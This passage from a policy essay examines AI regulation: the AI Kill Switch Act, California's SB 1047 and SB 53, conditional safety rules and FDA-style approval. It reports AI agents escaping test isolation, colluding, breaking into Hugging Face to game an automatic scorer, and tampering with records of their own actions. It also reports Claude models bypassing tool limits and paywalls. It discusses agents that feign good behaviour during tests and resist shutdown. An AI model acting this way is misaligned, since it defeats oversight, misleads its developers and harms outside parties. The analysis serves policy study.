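| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | An ability | No | The ability to do so is enough | A task that poses a serious risk | No exclusion |
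| SB 53, loss of control | An event | Not stated | Implied | Death or bodily injury | No exclusion |
| SB 53, deception | An event | No | Yes | Materially greater catastrophic risk | Excludes evaluations designed to elicit the deception |
| EU code of practice | A risk | No, but it is a listed source | People must lose reliable control | A systemic risk | No exclusion |
| AI Kill Switch Act, "loss-of-control scenario" | An event | Yes | No, but it is a listed example | None | Excludes all structured testing |
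| Latta amendment | A risk | No | People's control must fall substantially | None beyond that | Expressly includes testing |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026 two members of the U.S. House, the Democrat Ted Lieu of California and the Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas, put forward the *AI Kill Switch Act*. The bill would require large AI companies to keep a working way to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it.

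The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US market prices for cloud computing. If an H100 chip costs $2.50 an hour and runs at 40 per cent of its peak speed, $100 million buys about 5.8 × 10^25 operations, which falls between the European and Californian thresholds. Because the bill's threshold is set in dollars, the equivalent number of operations rises as computing gets cheaper. If the price halved, that number would double to about 1.2 × 10^26.

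A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and, with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts purely personal, academic and non-commercial use. If the revenue test applies to each model separately, a new model has no revenue from the previous year and is not covered in the year of its release, when its operator knows least about it. If the test applies to a company's AI business as a whole, new and unreleased models could be covered. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year thereafter, so the department could close any gap for new models without new legislation.

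Within the same 90 days, the department would have to issue a rule requiring covered companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The sponsors also describe a duty to be able to throttle a system, but in the text, throttling is one of several graduated measures that the Secretary only has to consider when writing the rule. The list also includes disabling a single capability and moving customers who depend on the system to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would have to weigh the risk of such measures disrupting critical infrastructure, since shutting down a system that hospitals or power companies rely on could do harm.

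Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", and the government's emergency power depends on the same term. Any of four occurrences outside testing would count:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
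- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill's examples of a loss-of-control scenario include altering safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitor and gaining access to the system's own weights. The core of the definition, however, requires only an unintended goal. Rozen (2026), in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, described the scenario as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend, but the bill has no general requirement of risk. An AI agent that games a customer's software tests could therefore arguably qualify.

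The Secretary could issue an order only after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a covered incident had occurred. A credible risk of one would not be enough. The order would have to be proportionate. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would verify compliance by audit or inspection.

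A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but the request would not suspend it. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The penalty for defying an order would be up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations.

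Several AI safety groups endorsed the bill. One objection is that whichever administration is in office would hold the power, a point Stan (2026) makes about President Trump's administration in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*. The requirement to consult two other officials offers little protection, because they serve the same president. Court review and a mandatory report to Congress are better safeguards against abuse, although a company could lose a lot of business before a court ruled.

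Supporters can reply that the government already intervenes with cruder tools. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models after researchers found a way around the safeguards on one of them. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill's announcement, the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), presents this as one of two episodes the bill addresses. Yet bypassing a model's safeguards is misuse by a person, and none of the four covered incidents clearly describes that.

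The bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair on 18 November, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If it doesn't pass by 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

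### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The other episode the sponsors cite began while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. OpenAI ran the models as agents in computing environments meant to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around this isolation in July 2026 and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model accounted for most of the activity, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

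METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The test's developers had unintentionally given many of the agents involved problems with no solution. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it pass them anyway. Some also altered parts of the records of their own actions because they wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers.

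METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. The records were so long that METR relied heavily on AI tools to read them, though it calls these tools often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, but METR reports that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the text notes. The broad sequence of events is well supported because OpenAI's own account agrees with it, but the detailed counts are less certain.

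All three elements of loss of control appear to some degree. The agents were clearly capable. OpenAI had given them the goal of passing the test, but nobody had asked them to attack another company, and some agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that this was outside their task before they went ahead. Others stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and information for the group, which is a clearer case of an unintended goal.

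Resistance to correction is the most debatable element. After an outage in early July, OpenAI's security team closed one route and rebuilt the affected system, which erased the agents' messages. By 8 July agents had found a new way to communicate. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and staff then began stopping the test runs. People could stop the system once they understood what it was doing, but for 11 days they did not know that they needed to. This was therefore a temporary loss of control.

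The developer's precautions mattered as much as the model. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. In later tests, adding the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT reduced the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Some agents also declined to take part. A law that classified models as controllable or uncontrollable without considering how companies run them would not account for much of this.

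### Anthropic's report of October 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes much milder events. During tests and internal work, Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around the limits of a web-browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

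ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in a police tip form that it might have information about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), its instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Police systems flagged the tip as spam. This was closer to a malfunction caused by incomplete instructions than to a loss of control. Working around a paywall or a tool's limits is closer to a loss of control, because the model has met a restriction and looked for another route.

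No court or regulator has published a ruling on how these definitions apply to the two cases, so the results below are an interpretation of the texts.

| Definition | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's October report |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Yes, as evidence of the ability | Weak evidence |
| SB 53, loss of control | No, as nobody was reported hurt | No |
| SB 53, deception | Probably | Unlikely |
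| EU code of practice | Yes, as evidence of the risk | Minor evidence |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Doubtful | Possible for internal use |
| Latta amendment | Yes | Unlikely, as control did not fall substantially |

SB 53's deception clause probably covers the OpenAI case because its exclusion for testing is narrow. The agents tampered with records, but OpenAI had designed the evaluation to draw out hacking skills, not tampering. Whether the episode demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk is debatable, but OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot".

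The Kill Switch Act excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the whole episode took place within a structured test. Homeland Security could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that Hugging Face's servers were not a controlled environment. But the bill does not set that condition for "other structured testing". It is also unclear whether the bill covers unreleased models. Broadband Breakfast reads it as covering only systems offered to third parties, but the bill's definition of a covered system mentions only cost.

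The exclusion for testing does not cover internal use. Anthropic might have to report a trivial workaround of a restriction within 15 days if a large enough Claude model used it during routine internal work and regulators read "goal" broadly. Yet OpenAI might have had no duty to report the hacking of another firm, because it happened during a test. Ending the exclusion once a test affects outside systems would remove most of this mismatch.

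### The case for not building such systems

A power to shut down an AI system only after an incident assumes that people will still be able to act by then. Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues argued in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* in April 2024, that governments should not rely on that assumption for the most capable agents. They focused on long-term planning agents, which choose actions by predicting how well each will serve a goal over a long period. Their main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to obtain as much of a numerical reward as possible.

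The argument starts from the fact that people who supply an agent's reward can also withhold it. A capable enough agent that plans far enough ahead could expect more reward if it took control of the source and prevented anyone from interfering. It could do this without any hostility to people, because keeping them from switching it off would be part of an effective plan.

A developer would want to test whether an agent would behave this way. If a test gives the agent a real opportunity to escape control, and the agent is capable enough to succeed, the test may cause the disaster it was meant to detect. A test that offers no real opportunity is safer, but a dangerous agent that recognises the test has a reason to behave well until it is released, so it would pass just as a safe agent would.

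Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not permit anyone to build such an agent, since no other method can yet establish that it is safe. They would enforce the ban through the resources needed to build one, including large amounts of compute and large pre-trained models that could be turned into agents. Regulators would estimate the resources needed to build a dangerously capable agent, set a limit cautiously below that estimate, and require developers to report any resources above the limit and how they use them. The ban would not cover weaker agents or systems that do not plan over long periods.

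Critics can dispute the assumption that training a system with reward makes it seek reward. In a 2022 essay, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward shapes a system's habits during training but does not necessarily become something the system seeks. The Hugging Face incident gives some support to each side. Many agents reasoned explicitly about how the scorer worked and went to great lengths to satisfy it, as Cohen and colleagues would predict. Others refused to take part, some on ethical grounds, and changes to the agents' instructions and surrounding software made a large difference to their behaviour. Training to maximise reward can evidently produce the feared behaviour, but does not always do so.

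The claim about testing is also open to challenge, because developers can study weaker versions of an agent, stage false opportunities that it takes for real ones, or examine its internal workings. Cohen and colleagues could reply that results from an agent fooled by a staged opportunity are weak evidence about a later agent that would not be fooled. OpenAI's evaluation was unsafe in just the way they describe, because the test itself led to the break-in. It was also very informative, because the agents left a long written record of their reasoning. That supports testing at the level of capability reached in mid-2026, but the attempts to alter records suggest that developers should not count on more capable agents to leave such an honest record.

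A more practical difficulty is deciding which systems the prohibition covers. Regulators cannot tell how far ahead a system plans from the number of operations used to train it, and a developer can turn a general model into an agent with much less computation than the original training took. Cohen and colleagues would therefore control the large pre-trained models as well as the agents. But companies use the same models for translation, search and writing software, so regulators would have to supervise a great deal of harmless work to prevent one forbidden use. They would also have to set a limit without knowing how capable a system must be to be dangerous, and if they waited for a dangerous agent to appear, the prohibition would come too late.

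## The argument for rules before dangerous capabilities appear

The risk of acting too late is also the main argument for advance requirements in general, meaning duties that apply before a developer trains or releases a model and before anyone has shown harm. The argument rests on four premises:

1. Dangerous capabilities can arrive without clear warning.
2. Some of the harm they could do is permanent.
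3. Nobody can recall a model after someone has published or stolen its weights.
4. Passing and enforcing a law can take longer than the interval between the warning and the harm.

If all four are true, a government that waits for proof of danger may not finish its law until after the damage is done, so the duties have to exist beforehand.

Two papers brought this case to a wide audience. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), Anderljung and colleagues described three problems: dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of released models, and capabilities spread quickly through publication, theft or imitation. They proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report, and a regulator with enforcement powers, possibly including licensing. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argued in *Science* in May 2024 that governments were far behind the technology.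 They wanted requirements that would tighten automatically when AI reached set capability milestones and relax if progress slowed.

### How much warning, and how much permanent harm

In one sense, there has been plenty of warning of dangerous capabilities. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that AI progress was fast but predictable. His *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) warned of a substantial risk that within two to three years AI systems could supply every missing step of a large-scale biological attack, unless developers added safeguards. Apparent leaps in ability may also result partly from how models are scored. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two California members of Congress, cited a 2023 analysis by Schaeffer and colleagues, which found that many such leaps came from all-or-nothing scoring. With partial credit, the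 same models seemed to improve steadily.

But some dangerous tasks are all-or-nothing in real life. Suppose a task has 20 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time completes the whole task about 1 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step it succeeds 36 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent it succeeds 82 per cent of the time. Steady improvement on the steps can therefore produce a steep rise in the ability to complete the whole task.

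Tests may miss that rise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The first premise is sound if a "clear warning" has to include a date and a form, which nobody could supply in 2023, but not if it means that nobody could see the general direction.

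The premises about permanent harm apply to a minority of cases. Most of the harm a chatbot does stops when the company changes or withdraws the model, but a company cannot undo a mass-casualty attack or the theft of a model's weights. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reported that no AI company then met the third of the research organisation RAND's five security levels, at which a company could probably stop criminal syndicates or disloyal insiders.

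Lofgren and Eshoo replied that governments should control the physical tools needed to make weapons, and that a California restriction on publishing models would not stop anyone from publishing them in another state. Controls on laboratory equipment are a sensible extra barrier to biological weapons, but they do nothing to prevent cyberattacks, which need no special materials. The point about other states supports federal or international law rather than delay.

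### The timing premise

The fourth premise can be written as a condition for waiting to work:

W > L + E

W is the time between a warning clear enough to make legislators act and the first serious harm. L is the time legislators take to pass a law, and E is the further time until an authority can enforce it.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act entered into force about 39 months later (L), in August 2024, and the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began 24 months after that (E), in August 2026. The whole process took more than five years. This total overstates the delay for frontier models, because the 2021 proposal had no duties for general-purpose models and legislators added them during the negotiations. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the total is about 44 months.

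Amodei's 2023 warning implied a W of 24 to 36 months, which is too short for the European timetable on either count. California can move faster. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), and the legislature passed it in under seven months. Its main penalties would have applied from January 2026, 23 months after its introduction, but the governor vetoed it. The weaker SB 53 took effect 29 months after Amodei's testimony.

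The capability seems to have appeared roughly when predicted. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices real help in making biological weapons. But no AI-assisted attack on the scale Amodei feared is publicly known. Harm also requires an attacker, so W can be much longer than the time a capability takes to appear.

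In June 2026, the United States took only days to act when it used export controls against two Anthropic models. It could move that quickly only because Congress had passed the export-control law years before, for other purposes. The case therefore supports creating powers in advance, though a critic might cite it as evidence that governments can act fast when they have to. It also shows how badly a law can fit when it is used for something it wasn't written for.

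Since nobody knows W beforehand, legislators have to weigh a gamble. Advance rules are worth having if

p × r × H > C

where p is the probability that the harm comes before a later law could take effect, H is the size of the harm, r is the share of it that the early rules would prevent, and C is what those rules cost, including lost benefits. As an illustration, take a 10 per cent chance of a $500 million disaster and rules that would prevent a fifth of the damage. Rules costing up to $10 million would be justified. A much larger H would justify much more, but however large H is, rules that prevent nothing are worth nothing. The main objections to early regulation are about r and C.

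### Rules written with too little information

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change its course easily but don't know enough about its effects to choose well. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so embedded in the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. Supporters of advance requirements emphasise how hard it is to act late, while opponents emphasise how little is known early on.

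Anthropic has some direct experience of that ignorance. In 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of promises to strengthen its safeguards as its models became more capable. In July 2024 it told a California legislative committee that senior staff had spent months drafting the policy, and that it still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch (Anthropic, 2024). Amodei later wrote that minor requirements on a fixed list could easily take up 95 per cent of the compliance effort, while the list missed some of the biggest risks. An AI company has an interest in saying this, but it is still informative because Anthropic wrote the rules itself, knew its own models and wanted the policy to work. A legislature would probably start with less information and find its mistakes harder to correct.

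Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to reverse. In this field, that means rules that require a safety process without dictating its contents, and thresholds that an agency can revise. In an August letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, Anthropic (2024) recommended this kind of adaptable regulation and suggested that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years. Adaptable rules lower C and allow r to improve. But they also give companies more room to set themselves easy standards, a weakness already visible in SB 53.

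### The dispute over evidence

Other critics accept that regulation may be necessary but want more evidence first. Seventeen researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024) that "highly committal" policy should require a high standard of evidence for the risks behind it. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted regulators to wait until they understood AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

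In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) answered that such a standard can delay action indefinitely, because companies hold much of the evidence and have little reason to release it. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the product but never published a report on what went wrong. Evidence is also easier to gather for harms that are easy to measure or have happened before. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth, and engineers had taken too much comfort from those successes.

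Casper and colleagues also compare the calls for more evidence with the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries' campaigns against regulation, and note that five of the 17 researchers had industry ties that the article did not list. This comparison is weaker than the rest of their case. When a doctor urged the US Congress in 1965 not to act on smoking without firmer evidence, the Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. By contrast, the evidence in 2024 that AI could cause a catastrophe was thin. People can abuse a demand for proof, as those industries did, but this demand may still have been reasonable.

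Casper and colleagues more usefully distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They argue that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessment, records of computing resources and incident reports. If a compute threshold covers a harmless model, the main drawback is some unnecessary paperwork.

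This argument answers the demand for evidence well when rules require companies to register or report. It is weaker for rules that restrict releases, which Casper and colleagues concede require carefully weighing benefits against drawbacks. More disclosure also does not guarantee better decisions, because companies can sway a regulator through the volume and technical complexity of what they submit. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) calls this problem information capture.

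### Rules that wait for a measurement

Conditional rules are meant to avoid the choice between acting early and waiting. Legislators or companies agree in advance which safeguards a model with a certain capability will require, and that development or release will stop until those safeguards are in place. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example in which the "tripwire" is a model's ability, through its advice, to give a malicious novice a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer whose model can do this must make sure that determined users cannot extract the advice and that terrorists are highly unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that can't ensure both should not deploy the model or even store it.

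The ideal test would measure whether novices with basic equipment and the model built a weapon more often than a control group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment safely, so testers use harmless substitutes or, more often, questions that are much easier than the real task. They reason that a model that fails the easy version would also fail the hard one. Because a model may do better with different prompts, further training or extra tools, the safeguards should begin when tests suggest that the tripwire is near. This buffer makes a late response less likely, but it also burdens some models that would never have reached the tripwire.

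People who disagree about how soon the danger will come can support the same conditional rule, because those who expect it late or never also expect the rule to require little of them beyond testing. The 17 researchers asked for a blueprint that matches policy responses to conditions that may arise. Transformer, a publication about AI, noted that this closely resembles if-then commitments.

Under a conditional law, legislators do their work before the warning, so afterwards time is needed only to measure the capability and enforce the safeguards. But the law still has to be passed in advance, and someone has to define the trigger. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (2024) would leave national AI safety institutes to decide when AI comes too close to loss of control, and one reader objected that this postpones the crucial detail. Collingridge's problem of early ignorance therefore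 remains, though it is smaller.

Developers can also fail to keep their promises when the time comes to act on them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes triggers that people might have written in 2020, such as an AI that behaves deceptively or pretends to share its developer's aims, and argues that models have since met or nearly met them while development continued. Nobody had made those commitments, so this is weak evidence that written ones fail, but it does suggest that people get used to warning signs. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends that states have the power to verify and enforce developers' commitments, which would make the commitments harder to ignore.

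### Why some duties would start before release

Testing a model just before release protects customers and the public from the finished product, but the model can do harm before then. The company may already use it to write software or run experiments, a thief may copy its weights, or it may act outside its instructions during training and testing. Most of the activity in the Hugging Face break-in came from an unreleased model, so a test just before release would have come too late.

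Belfield proposes starting with a notice to the government before each frontier training run. As risks grow, developers could be required to submit a risk assessment covering expected capabilities, security and testing plans, and eventually to get prior approval, as with rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. He expects the assessment to add little work because companies already plan such runs carefully. In 2023 Amodei likewise recommended tests at regular checkpoints during training, so that developers could deal with a dangerous ability before training went too far. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies voluntarily promised to assess risks "before and during training", as appropriate, according to *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025).

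An assessment made before training has to predict the model's capabilities. In July 2024, Anthropic objected that a developer cannot describe every later test in reproducible detail before starting a training run that lasts months. Developers can more easily meet security and shutdown requirements in advance, because these don't depend on knowing what the model will be able to do.

One informal proposal from the AI safety community would set two thresholds for the amount of computing power used in a training run. Independent inspectors would supervise runs above the lower threshold and test the models at intervals. They could pause training, but the developer could appeal. A fixed share of each run's computing power would be set aside for their work. Runs above the higher threshold would be illegal unless a supermajority of an expert board and every participating government approved them.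 Both thresholds would rise slightly every day to avoid a sudden jump when a pause ends, and a quick formal procedure would lower them after discoveries that make training more efficient.

The proposal counts all the computation behind a model, including the training of any earlier model that it builds on or that generated its data. A developer who spent 2 × 10^25 operations training on text written by a model trained with 9 × 10^25 would have a total of at least 1.1 × 10^26. This stops developers from avoiding a threshold by splitting the work between models. It would also put a small translation tool adapted from a frontier model above the threshold, so inspectors would spend time on harmless projects. The proposal does not specify how anyone would verify the count.

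### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) has been the fullest legislative test of these ideas so far. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and costing more than $100 million to train, along with certain large modifications of those models. At the chip price and speed assumed above for the AI Kill Switch Act, 10^26 operations cost about $172 million, so a model that met the compute threshold would normally have met the cost threshold too. If prices halved, the same run would cost $86 million and fall outside the bill. A state agency would have revised the compute threshold every year from 2027, but the cost threshold would have changed only with inflation.

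Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run and of every copy under its control. The shutdown duty did not cover copies that others had downloaded, which the developer could not recall. The developer also had to write and follow a safety protocol that described its tests and the conditions for a shutdown, and publish a redacted copy. It had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant harm on the scale of mass casualties or $500 million in damage from certain causes, including weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and crimes committed by a model with little human oversight.

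Before using a model for anything beyond training and evaluation, including ordinary work inside the company, the developer would also have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and add safeguards. The developer could not have used or released the model if an unreasonable risk remained. Yearly outside audits would have begun in 2026. Companies that ran large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to shut down those customers' work.

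California's Attorney General could sue over a violation that caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. If the compute cost $100 million, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance before any harm occurred. The bill did not require a permit, though an early draft came closer. That draft would have let developers determine before training that they could reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities, which is very hard to establish about a model that does not yet exist.

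Supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported that OpenAI wanted federal regulation instead and that Google and Meta also raised concerns. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements "premature", and Andreessen Horowitz (2024) predicted that the bill would damage innovation and investment. Lofgren and Eshoo argued that the standards and tests the bill relied on were badly underdeveloped. They also worried that it would discourage developers from publishing their models, which smaller firms and outside researchers depend on.

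Anthropic took a position between the two camps. In July it asked legislators to replace most enforcement before harm with deterrence. Companies would write their own safety plans, and a company whose poor plan contributed to a catastrophe would share the liability. This approach uses developers' knowledge and spares the state from guessing at best practice. But liability deters a company only up to what it can pay, and damages cannot reverse mass casualties. Anthropic also thought deterrence should appeal to honest sceptics, who could ignore risks they didn't believe in "at their own peril", though most of the harm would fall on other people. After amendments that went about halfway towards its requests, Anthropic wrote in August that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", and doubted that Congress would act in time.

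Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September and gave his reasons in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He objected that it selected models by cost and size, although smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so it could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to basic functions of large models. He wrote that any such law should rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities are developing. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action called the veto a setback for responsible AI development.

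Even as he vetoed the bill, Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, so the veto did not reject the timing argument. He added that the state might have to act alone if Congress did not. He was right that small models can also be dangerous, but that is a better reason to add them to the law than to leave large ones out. His point about the setting in which a model is used makes sense for a hiring tool or a medical product, but much less for theft or loss of control, which can happen before a model has any customers. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so he evidently did not regard a compute threshold as reason enough for a veto. SB 53 left out the vetoed bill's shutdown requirement, outside audits and ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

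### Amodei's change of position

In 2023 Amodei asked for mandatory tests during development and before release, and suggested that the law could require models to pass them. He accepted that this might slow AI development substantially. By 2025 Anthropic was backing transparency laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei explained why he thought transparency had been the right approach in 2023 and 2024 but no longer was.

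Amodei wrote that in those years it was clear AI might one day help make biological weapons or behave destructively on its own, but much less clear what form the risks would take or how to test for and reduce them. Detailed legislation would probably have created pointless requirements and missed the main dangers, whereas disclosure would provide evidence for a better law. He now considers the risks established, above all by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, and supports binding rules that include mandatory outside testing.

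This account is consistent with Collingridge's dilemma, but it leaves out Amodei's own request for mandatory tests in 2023. His forecast of serious danger within two to three years was fairly accurate. If Congress had acted on his testimony and moved as fast as California, tests would have been mandatory by about the time he now says they became necessary. Anthropic's trouble with its own policy suggests, however, that the first version would have needed a lot of correction. The new evidence did not come mainly from transparency laws, since SB 53 had been in force for only about five months when he wrote and his main example was a model his own company had built.

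Amodei worries that the measures governments are now taking are at least a year behind the technology, yet he recommends the same patience about the next stage. He writes that the most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes and could then need much stricter controls, but that legislators should not get ahead of themselves. He does want them to lay the foundations for a faster response. Those foundations would avoid much of the delay if they included legal powers that take effect once a specified capability is measured. If they only provided better information, Congress would still have to start from the beginning after the warning came, and Amodei says it can take several years to act.

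## The argument that developers should prove safety as drug makers do

Duties that start early can still differ in who has to produce the evidence. Under California's SB 53, a developer may release a frontier model without persuading anyone that it is safe. In an approval regime, a company may not sell its product until a public authority permits it, so the company has to make its case first and does not get permission if the evidence is inconclusive. Medicines are the usual example. *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026) reported that Geoffrey Hinton called in October 2026 for an approval system for AI like that of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to a Chinese report of the interview, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), Hinton reasoned that a drug company has to convince the FDA before it sells anything, at a cost of around a billion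 dollars, and that AI companies should face at least the same demand.

The idea had briefly come close to becoming government policy that spring. In May Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to President Trump, said the White House was studying an order under which some AI models would be released after being "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The technology industry and other White House officials objected. The order that Trump signed on 2 June asks some companies to voluntarily give the government 30 days to review their models before release, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026).

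### What a drug maker has to show

A company needs no approval to look for a new drug. It chooses a compound and tests it in the laboratory and on animals to learn how the body absorbs it and whether it is toxic. Before giving it to people, the company must file an application with the FDA that includes the animal results and toxicity data. An ethics board also reviews the trial plan, and the trials then usually run in three phases. The figures below come from *Safe before sale* (2023), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, of what AI regulators could learn from the FDA.

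| Phase | Participants | Length | What the trial examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Usually fewer than 100 | Several months | Safety and dosage |
| 2 | Up to several hundred people with the disease | Up to two years | Whether the drug works, and its side effects |
| 3 | Up to 3,000 | One to four years | Whether the drug works, and adverse reactions |

According to the FDA, about 25 to 30 per cent of drugs in phase 3 move on to the next stage. Most drugs that have passed two rounds of human trials therefore fail, which is a good reason not to rely on a maker's confidence alone.

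The company then submits all its animal and human data. FDA reviewers examine the data, sometimes inspect the company's records and sites, and may consult outside experts. They can approve the drug, refuse it or ask for more studies. After approval, the company must report harmful effects, and the FDA can order further trials, change the label or take the drug off the market.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this "approval regulation" and attribute its strength to combining compulsory tests with a veto. The regulator sets a higher bar than the company would set for itself, so the company tests more. A company with other drugs in development also has a reason to deal honestly with officials who will judge those drugs later. Most of the cost comes from the trials rather than the final decision.

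### How the burden moved to the maker

Until 1938, American law let companies sell a new medicine without testing whether it was poisonous. In 1937, a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical related to antifreeze. It killed 105 patients, according to the study *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*. Inspectors tracked down about 234 of the 240 gallons made, and the rest caused all the deaths.

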